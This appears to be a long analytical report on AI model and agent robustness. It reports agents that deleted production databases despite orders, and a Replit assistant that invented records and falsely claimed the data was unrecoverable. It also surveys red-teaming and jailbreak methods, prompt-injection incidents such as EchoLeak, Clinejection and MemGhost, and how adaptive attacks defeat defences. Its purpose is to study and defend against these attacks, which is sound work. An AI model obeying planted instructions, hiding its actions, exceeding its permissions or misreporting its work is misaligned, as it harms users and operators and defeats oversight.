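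OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model, GPT-Red, specifically to find attacks. It trained the target models at the same time, rewarding them for resisting attacks and for finishing their original tasks. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the human participants when it wrote one attack without feedback, and did better when it could query the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the human participants or GPT-5.5.

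GPT-Red found working attacks against every model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.6. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and describes it as its most robust model so far, but Wallace and colleagues still consider robustness "far from solved". GPT-Red often had more information than an outside attacker would, including the target's full record of actions and its token probabilities, but it could change only one tool result or a limited set of files, as a real attacker might.

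### Do newer versions resist better?

Franco's study compared three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. According to the white paper, the institute is not affiliated with Anthropic. But the lab developed HackAgent, the open-source program that ran the attacks, so it has some interest in showing that such testing is necessary.

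All three models faced two kinds of attack. In a tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising ones and rewrites them for up to three rounds. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once as a plausible appeal and gets no feedback. An attack counted as successful if at least four of the five judges found the reply harmful. The table gives results in per cent.

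| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, tree search | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Success, one-shot persuasion | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Success, both together | 5.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Success among replies, tree search | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Success among replies, persuasion | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, regardless of how many judges had to vote that a response was a failure. Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Opus 4.8 when more than two votes were required, but a lower one when one or two were enough.

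Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from returning no reply. Franco treats refusal and robustness separately, which helps explain the difference between the models. But an attacker who receives no reply gains nothing, so success rates across all attempts are the better measure of risk. An operator also needs to know how often the model fails to reply to harmless requests, which these tests didn't measure.

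The results also moved in different directions for different subjects. The tree search's success rate on child safety fell from 18.6 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 10.2 per cent for Fable 5 and 5.5 per cent for Fable 5.1. For persuasion on criminal and economic subjects, the rate fell from 4.9 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 0.5 per cent for Fable 5, then rose to 15.7 per cent for Fable 5.1. A company that uses a model for one purpose can't infer from an overall rate whether an update has made that use safer.

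A change in the attacking model weakens the claim that Fable 5.1 is a step backwards. Franco used one Qwen model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one against Fable 5.1. According to the white paper, a stronger attacker should raise success rates roughly evenly across attack types, but the rise was concentrated in persuasion. This argument isn't convincing, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacking model writes, while a tree search can use feedback to make up for weak writing. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

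Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it up, succeeded much less often, in 0.17 per cent of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent against Fable 5. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for tree search, because Franco counts each disguised prompt as an attempt but a whole search as only one. Each request had six disguises, so at most about 1 per cent of requests got through to Opus 4.8 in any disguise, which is still far below the rate for tree search.

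### Do larger models resist better?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested older models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacks added meaningless tokens to the end of the text, in one case chosen by the gradient-guided search that Zou and colleagues developed.

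Among models without safety training, larger ones were harder to attack on only some tasks. On the film review task, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another despite having more than 50 times as many parameters.

The researchers then trained models on attacked inputs and measured how the computing cost of attack grew with the cost of this training. To keep a success rate of 2 per cent, an attacker needs computation A when the defender has spent computation D on training. Their results follow roughly this pattern:

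> A = c × Dˢ, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. Attackers therefore had the advantage at every model size tested. But larger models had a higher c, so each attack took more compute for a given amount of training. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, large trained models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

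The formula compares how fast the two costs grow, not their totals. A developer trains a model once for all its users, while the attackers in this study had to search again for each input, which favours the defender. Attackers who can reuse their work spend much less per attack, as Gemini 4 Argon's saved strategies show.

Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 14 billion parameters, were better at resisting attacks that sought harmful text. They attribute this to the models' safety training. But *JailBound* (2026) used a different attack on the same family and found success rates of 16 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters, 51 per cent at 7 billion, 60 per cent at 14 billion and 20 per cent at 32 billion. A small model may look safer because it can't write a useful harmful answer, but that wouldn't explain the drop at 32 billion.

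A model can also seem robust to prompt injection because it is bad at using tools. In one of Reflection's two tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out only 4.6 per cent of planted instructions, but it completed just 22 per cent of its users' tasks even without an attack.

Comparisons across companies suggest that training matters more than general ability. In the Gray Swan competition, a model's score on hard science questions correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (−0.31, which could be chance). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both capable recent models, each failed in 99 of the 100 Google DeepMind scenarios.

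*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in technical documents succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 per cent with the older GPT-4o and more than 83 per cent with three small open models. These models differ in age, size and developer, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause. Success also depended heavily on the kind of instruction. GPT-4o obeyed 30 per cent of commands to override its instructions but falsified information in every trial designed to make it do so.

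### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it acts has a chance to detect that an instruction came from a web page and not from its user. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 OpenAI research by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that using more computation when a model answers can reliably improve its robustness.

Dziemian and colleagues directly compared two versions of Kimi K2, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. They used 2,449 attacks from the Gray Swan competition that had each succeeded against at least one model. The attacks succeeded 30 per cent of the time against the reasoning version and 35 per cent against the other. Participants had developed some of the attacks against the reasoning version, which put it at a disadvantage, so the true benefit of reasoning may be larger. But this is a single pair of models, and they may differ in more than their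 reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning can also help an attacker. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked several models with and without access to their written reasoning. With access, it succeeded against a copy of itself in 39 scenarios, up from 27, and against Gemini 4 Argon in 8, up from 0. It gained only two scenarios each against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. Hiding the reasoning from outsiders therefore makes some attacks harder, but it also makes it harder for users to check what went wrong.

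Attackers can imitate a model's reasoning even when they can't read it. Ye and colleagues showed that models may mistake such an imitation for their own reasoning, and GPT-Red used the same approach to extract simulated private data. In the public competition, imitated reasoning had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3 per cent. Most of the models in the competition had reasoning switched off, so this result doesn't show that longer reasoning makes the problem worse.

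None of these experiments varied the length of reasoning while keeping everything else fixed. The Google DeepMind table does show that extensive reasoning isn't enough to prevent successful attacks, since all the models in it ran with a high reasoning setting.

### What has become harder for attackers

Attacks written against earlier models fail much more often against some newer ones. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45 per cent worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The organisers had given each developer the attacks on its own models, so part of this improvement may come from training on very similar examples.

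Finding a new attack by hand can also take more attempts. In the competition, participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ready-made software doesn't easily replace this manual work. Kurakin and colleagues found only one public, reproducible adaptive attack program, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its filters on.

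But attackers may not need much expert time if a model does the searching. The six successes against the same filtered product came from a swarm that used GLM-5.3. Franco's attacks on Claude also used open-weight models, which had around 30 billion parameters, and involved no human expert. Most of the successful searches needed only one or two rounds.

People can often reuse an attack that has worked on a robust model. Attacks that had worked on the Claude and GPT models in the competition succeeded at least half the time when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, with success rates between 44 and 81 per cent.

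## How does a perturbed output become an operational loss?

An attack can succeed without causing a loss. Kurakin and colleagues mostly got agents to take harmless actions in test scenarios, but the same attack on an agent with access to a company's bank account could lose the company money. The loss depends largely on the system around the model: what the model is allowed to do, who can put text in front of it, whether it can send data out, and whether anyone checks its actions in time. It also depends on how many organisations use the same model, because their systems may all fail together.

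### Access and human checks

At a security conference in August 2026, researchers from Zenity took control of AI browsers, in which an agent reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, the damage depended on what each browser could access. Perplexity's Comet could write files on the user's computer, so one calendar invitation was enough to take over the machine. The researchers could not get Gemini in Google's Chrome to tamper with local files, but they got it to delete servers at Amazon Web Services. Google patched every flaw Zenity reported, and Perplexity fixed the one that had exposed the computer. Other companies said they could not reproduce some of the flaws or did not think them worth fixing.

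An attacker also needs a way to get text to the model. Email is an easy way because anyone who knows an address can write to it. A 2026 Menlo report found that 36 per cent of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20 per cent to their financial accounts, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*.

A human check prevents a loss only if it comes before the action. The agent Manus could detect a command planted in an email and warn its owner. But when researchers at Salt Labs disguised a command with an unusual encoding, Manus ran it first and sent the warning afterwards, TechRadar reports. Its developer has since fixed the flaw. A late warning is useful if the owner can undo the action, but the theft of a file can't be undone.

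Attackers may also fake the approval. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for a click before it starts any of nine built-in tasks, but the security company Manifold Security found that it never checked whether a person had made the click. Another browser extension could forge the click and have the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. The flaw was in ordinary software, so a more robust model would not have prevented the attack.

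Even a genuine check can fail when it becomes routine. A reviewer who approves 200 harmless actions a day and sees a harmful one twice a year has little reason to read each request closely.

### A three-part test for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. The danger arises when an agent combines:

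- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, which includes any text or image that an attacker might control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Data theft requires private data to steal, untrusted content through which the attacker can reach the model, and external communication to send the data out. The test for these three conditions assumes that the model will eventually follow a planted instruction, because it processes instructions and documents in one stream of tokens. An operator can therefore apply it without knowing the attack success rate.

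External communication covers more than sending messages. An agent that can't send email may still be able to leak stolen data by loading an image from a web address that contains it. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It let an agent read public reports that anyone could file, read private code, and publish changes that others could see.

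Willison lists 17 products in which researchers found such flaws between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and several from Google and Microsoft. The developers fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The models presumably remained just as likely to follow planted instructions.

An agent can start to fail the test after an organisation has approved it. The company PromptArmor found that the connectors between AI models and outside services often gain new functions without the user's control, according to *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's summary of four research projects. A connector that could only read messages when the organisation assessed it might later be able to send them.

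The test covers only theft. An agent that cannot send data out or has no access to secrets can still delete a database or pay a false invoice, so an operator has to assess those losses separately.

### A rare event at high volume

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A firm's model reads N = 10,000 documents a day. A share h of them is hostile, here 1 in 100,000, and each hostile document has a chance s = 1 per cent of succeeding. The expected number of successes per day is:

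> N × h × s = 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.001

The firm should expect about one success in 1,000 days. It would learn very little from two years without an incident, because the chance of 730 days without a success is 48 per cent even if the estimate is right.

The estimate no longer holds once someone targets the firm. An attacker who sends 100 hostile documents a day can expect one success a day without improving the attack. If the attacker also rehearses on a copy of the agent, s may rise. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether anyone has a reason to attack this firm, which no test of the model can measure.

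To turn successes into money, multiply by the share u that no check stops and the average loss L:

> expected loss per day = N × h × s × u × L

If u is one half and L is $200,000, the untargeted attacks cost an average of $100 a day. Ordinary errors could easily cost more. If a supplier's new invoice layout makes the model misread 1 document in 1,000, and half of these errors slip through at $50 each, the firm loses $250 a day. The firm will notice these steady losses and can budget for them, whereas the attacks may cost nothing for years and then $200,000 at once.

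### How common is hostile text?

The share of hostile documents differs between a public inbox and an internal archive, and few measurements exist for either, but the public web is easier to study. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched monthly snapshots of the English-speaking web, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. Software picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, Gemini assessed the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it seemed out of place, and people then reviewed the results.

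Most of the pages the software flagged were harmless articles about prompt injection that quoted examples of it. Many of the real cases were pranks or polite requests, such as asking AI tools to include certain context in their summaries. Other sites promoted their own business to AI assistants or tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few tried to steal data, and several tried to delete the files on the user's machine.

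The number of malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would roughly triple in a year, though three months is a short basis for a forecast. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be dozens of cases or thousands. The researchers found little sign of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. But they could have missed more skilful attackers, because they searched for typical phrases and the snapshots leave out most social media.

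The security company Forcepoint found text that was more obviously meant to make money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that one page contained complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, addressed to agents that could make payments. Another had text meant to direct agents' payments to a donation link. The same templates appeared on several sites, which suggests that the people behind them shared tools. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports web-based attacks outside the laboratory. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on agents by August 2026. All of this is evidence of attempts, but a payment instruction on a web page doesn't show that any agent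 has paid.

Established companies also plant instructions, so a firm that treats only unknown websites as untrusted could overlook a major supplier. As part of its measures against abuse, Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer and for the agents' operating instructions. It said in December 2026 that it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

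### EchoLeak: one email to an office assistant

In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' own account, which follows the path from input to loss quite closely:

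1. An outsider sends an email that reads like ordinary business instructions to the employee. It never mentions AI, so Microsoft's detector for prompt injection does not flag it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, and its reply includes a web address that contains sensitive information from the employee's files.
3. The employee's browser opens the address automatically, because the reply presents it as an image. Microsoft had filters against outside links and unapproved websites, but both had gaps.
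4. The information arrives at the attacker's server. The email has also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee sees nothing suspicious.

Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions. The employee did nothing wrong, and according to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

As far as anyone knows, the last step never happened to a real victim. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in commercial use. That is an overstatement, since the paper also reports no evidence that anyone used the attack outside research. Aim Labs belonged to a company that sells protection against such attacks, so it had reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft treated the flaw as real and issued a fix.

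### Cline: from a bug report to a software release

Cline is a popular AI coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Willison (2026) notes that the agent's prompt included the report's title. The agent could also run commands and edit files, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains, although sorting reports should hardly require either.

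The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that instructions in a title could make the agent run an attacker's code (*Clinejection*, 2026). Because the agent shared temporary storage with the separate process that published new versions of Cline, that code could interfere with the process and steal its publishing credentials. Anyone with those credentials could send malicious software to millions of developers, by Khan's estimate.

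Snyk, a security company, says Khan first reported the problem on January 1, 2026. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reconstructs what followed, partly from public GitHub records. On January 28, another user filed a report whose title contained planted instructions, then filed a series of test reports over the next few days. Khan sent a last email on February 7, received no answer, and published the flaw on February 9. Cline's developers removed it about half an hour later.

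The company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), confirms that someone used a stolen publishing token to release an altered version of Cline on February 17. The only change was a command that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports about 4,000 downloads, but fewer machines may have been compromised than the title implies, because download counts usually include repeated and automated installations.

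Grith states as fact that the attacker obtained the token through the sorting agent. The dates are consistent with this, but another report, listed in the AI Incident Database, calls the route through shared storage only "suspected". Khan, who had published a working method, says he tested it only on a copy of Cline's code.

Unlike EchoLeak, this attack did real damage. Developers received software they had not asked for, with broad access to their machines, and Cline had to withdraw a release and investigate. The damage could have been much worse if the attacker had installed a program designed to steal passwords instead of OpenClaw, which is legitimate. Repairing the first weakness also did not undo its effects, as the token still worked eight days after Cline had removed the sorting agent.

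### MemGhost: a false memory

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether one email could plant a false note in a personal agent's memory. Its main target was OpenClaw, which can read its user's email, run tasks on a schedule and keep notes about the user between conversations. In one case, the false note was that the user's daily limit for Zelle, an American payment service, was now $10,000 (The Hacker News, *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents*, 2026).

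The attacker could not query the victim's agent or learn from a failed attempt. The researchers therefore built an imitation of a personal agent and used reinforcement learning to train a model, MemGhost, to write the emails. They rewarded MemGhost when the imitation saved the false note and did not mention it in its reply. They then tested MemGhost on 56 new cases. An attack counted as a full success only if the agent saved the note, the user saw no sign of it, and the note changed the agent's behaviour in a later conversation. The table shows the results as percentages. In background mode the agent checks email on a schedule, and in foreground mode it checks email because the user has asked it to.

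| Model and mode | Note saved | No visible sign | Later effect | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background | 96.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.4, foreground | 94.6 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, foreground | 51.8 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, background | 94.6 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 78.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, foreground | 98.2 | 21.4 | 85.7 | 21.4 |

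Five hand-written attacks never achieved a full success against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a static test would have missed the weakness.

MiniMax-M2.5 did better in foreground mode by accident, because it tended to write out its reasoning in the visible reply, where the user could have seen what it was doing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users will find such attacks harder to notice as agents get better at working silently.

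Vedomosti links the July attacks to Willison's three conditions, but a false memory can do harm when fewer are met. The agent only has to read untrusted email and save notes, and the user may then act on its wrong advice. The loss could come weeks later in a conversation with no hostile text, so a filter that checks only the current prompt for planted instructions might find nothing. The user would also have trouble tracing the advice back to the email.

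The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost money to one. The Hacker News points out that each test began with the email already in the inbox, so a spam filter might have stopped some of the attacks. The researchers also assumed that users do not read their agent's notes. When the false note concerned cybersecurity, the agents usually saved it but acted on it less often, perhaps because of their safety training.

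### Losses without an attacker

Many recorded losses involve no hostile input. The security company Cyera studied 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, an article on the Russian news site RIAMO, reports that companies' own agents caused harm in 188 cases without a hacker or a disloyal employee. Cyera recorded actual damage in 137 cases, and in 65 of these an agent had deleted data. Almost every time, the agent had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running a dangerous command.

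In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS deleted the working database and its backups in a few seconds, despite safety instructions. An internal agent at Amazon Web Services disabled part of a working environment, and the affected service was down for about 13 hours. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite orders to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that another agent ran up a bill of that size for cloud computing.

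These cases still matter for robustness because an attacker who takes over an agent gains its permissions. If an agent can delete the backups by mistake, a planted instruction can make it delete them. The cases also suggest that the size of a loss depends more on what the agent is permitted to do than on why it went wrong.

Public reports don't reliably show what share of incidents are accidents and what share are attacks. Companies notice when a database is deleted, but they may never notice that an agent has leaked a file, and they may keep the leak secret if they do. Cyera's figures for deleted data seem more reliable than any current estimate of data theft, even though Cyera sells data security and so benefits from a long list of incidents.

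The cases in 2026 in which AI developers' own agents broke into outside systems during tests were mostly not failures under hostile input either.

### Many users, one model

A second human reviewer may catch the first one's mistake, but a second copy of the same model is likely to repeat it, as are the copies used by many other companies.

Suppose that each of 1,000 companies has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 10 companies fail in a typical year, and the number stays between 3 and 20 in nearly every year. If all the companies depend on one model with one hidden flaw, there could instead be a 99 per cent chance that none fail and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average is 10 failures a year in both cases. But if all 1,000 companies failed in the same year, an insurer that could easily pay for 20 failures might go bankrupt,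 and customers could not switch to an unaffected competitor.

EchoLeak came close to this extreme. Over 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, as Reddy and Gujral note, and none could have protected itself by changing its settings. The shared system also made the repair easier, because Microsoft could fix the flaw on its own servers without customers having to do anything. It did so in May 2025, about four months after learning of the flaw. A central fix protected Cline's users less, because the altered program was already on their machines when the company withdrew it.

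Products that look different can share a weakness too. The MemGhost emails were trained on an imitation of OpenClaw, but they fully succeeded in 80.4 and 82.1 per cent of background tests on two other agent programs, both running GPT-5.4. When Zhang and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's text files with a separate memory database, the rate was 85.7 per cent. Buying a different program may therefore add little variety if it runs on the same model. Changing the model didn't stop the attack, although it succeeded less often with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

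Decision bias can spread in the same way. If ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 1 in 10 billion. If they all rely on one model that gives them the same answer about each applicant, the chance is 10 per cent. Real employers fall between these extremes, since they use different job descriptions and may overrule the model. An audit of any single employer would find the same error rate whether the errors were independent or shared, so it could not detect applicants whom all ten reject.

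### Robots and vehicles

When a model controls a machine, a wrong output can move the machine in a way that may injure someone before anybody can step in. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

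*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the lighting, the background, the arrangement of objects, the sensor noise and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes cut success rates from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent, and changes to the camera angle and starting position were among the most damaging. A delivery worker could cause such a change by bumping into the camera.

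Further tests showed that rewording the instruction made little difference because the models largely ignored it and repeated movements that suited the familiar scene. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports similar behaviour: robots kept grasping after the researchers replaced the target object. Since a model that ignores its instructions can pass a rewording test, testers also need to make changes that should alter the action, like the higher credit score in Chun and Elkins's loan case.

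These are natural perturbations in simulation, and a failed task in a simulated kitchen harms nobody. In a warehouse, the same failure might only mean a dropped box if the robot is slow and works behind a fence. How much harm a robot's failure can do depends on its speed, weight and distance from people, just as the harm from an office agent's failure depends on its permissions.

Attackers can also reach such machines through their cameras. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading written commands on signs within view of models that steered vehicles, chose drone landing sites or tracked objects from the air. The signs could redirect the models in simulation and on a small robotic vehicle. The attacker needs only a printed sign beside the road, not access to the vehicle's software.

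A vehicle must read the text on a street, including signs, road markings and advertisements, and anyone can add to that text. The vehicle therefore can't avoid untrusted content, and at speed a person has no time to approve each decision. Whether a misread sign leads to a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle. If the language model only suggests a route and a separate system brakes for obstacles, the result may be a wrong turn. The sign experiments tested models whose output directly influenced the machine's next action, so they don't give an accident rate for vehicles on public roads.

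## Which defences hold, and at what cost?

Attackers can study a defence and adapt to it, so a useful test has to include attacks designed for that defence. Many developers instead test against attacks that already existed when they built the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

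### Why static tests mislead

Three of the 12 defences only change the prompt. Two of these target prompt injection: spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel, had success rates as low as 1 per cent against these defences. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the planted text, tried each version on the defended agent and developed the most promising ones further. This search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. Two kinds of adaptive attack succeeded 96 and 98 per cent of the time against the third defence, RPO, which adds an optimised passage to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks.

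Developers often use known attacks to design or train defences, so a defence may depend on quirks of those attacks and miss others that lack them. For a cruder example than real defences, suppose a filter blocks 500 known attack texts by exact comparison. It would get a perfect score on a test made up of those texts but stop nothing else.

An attack's success rate can also be low for reasons that have little to do with the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence, so a similarly low rate with a defence in place would not show that the defence worked.

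*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power, because it tests whether each defence can be broken, not how much computing power that takes. Ma and colleagues show that it can take little. They gave a language model six rounds to improve each planted text, telling it how often each version had worked but not which defence was in place. PIGuard, a filter for prompt injection, had stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0 per cent of the improved attacks succeeded.

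A defence that survives an automated search may still be insecure. On a subset of the scenarios in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human participants together broke every scenario. More than 500 people competed, which makes this a severe test, but a popular product may attract more attackers.

### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, a model practises on attacks while it learns. The objective combines a search for the worst input with a search for the best parameters, θ:

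> minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ the maximum of J(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in S(x) ]

Here y is the right answer, J measures how wrong the output is, and S(x) contains the variants of x that should not change the answer. For each example, the inner step attacks the current model, usually with projected gradient descent. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked input. Because the attack changes as the model changes, the model can't succeed by memorising a fixed list of attacks.

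Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, because each update needs ten gradient calculations for the attack and one for the model. It may also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that fragile features help with prediction, a model that learns not to rely on them loses some useful evidence. The training protects only against the kinds of changes it includes, so a network trained against tiny pixel changes may still fail on a rotated picture.

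The inner step is much slower for text because the attacker must search through discrete tokens, so developers have often trained models on attacks generated by simpler means. Three of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* work this way. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and in every case tested against StruQ, which targets prompt injection. Meta SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2 per cent, but an adaptive search raised it to 96 per cent. OpenAI's joint training of GPT-Red and its target models is closer to the min-max objective because the attacker keeps adapting.

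Developers can also train a model on conflicts between instructions and reward it for following the source with more authority. This teaches the model how the roles rank, but the model still has to identify each text's role. Most of the attacks on StruQ imitated a system prompt, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a text's role partly from its style.

### Classifiers for inputs and outputs

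A classifier can screen text before the model reads it or before the user sees the reply. Operators like this because they can add it without changing the main model. But a classifier is also a neural network that attackers can fool. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacks got past three prompt injection detectors more than 90 per cent of the time, and past PIGuard 71 per cent of the time. That is far above the 28.0 per cent in Ma and colleagues' test, perhaps because the attackers could see the detector's confidence score. Many successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless material.

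Detectors already make agents less useful by blocking harmless text. PIGuard and another detector, ProtectAI, reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model that Ma and colleagues tested. Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a firm reads 10,000 documents a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is hostile, and its detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless documents. The detector will flag about 100 harmless documents a day, but a hostile one will arrive only about every ten days, so there will be about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack.

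Classifiers have done better against jailbreaks in one narrow field. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers to recognise requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the training examples from a constitution, which is a written description of what to allow and what to block. In the original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the reply as the model wrote it. This design added 23 per cent to computing costs and refused 0.38 per cent of real requests.

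Attackers learned to disguise harmful replies so that they looked harmless unless read alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. To save money, it then had a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

The final version starts with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations that the main model has already produced. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent 5.5 per cent of real traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combined their scores.

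Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on many weapons questions. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it produced fairly detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Real requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
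| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

There is stronger evidence that cost fell than that robustness improved. If the final system were no more robust than the one before it, there would still be about a 50 per cent chance of testers finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. Even with the failure rate of the oldest system in the table, the chance would be about 12 per cent. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

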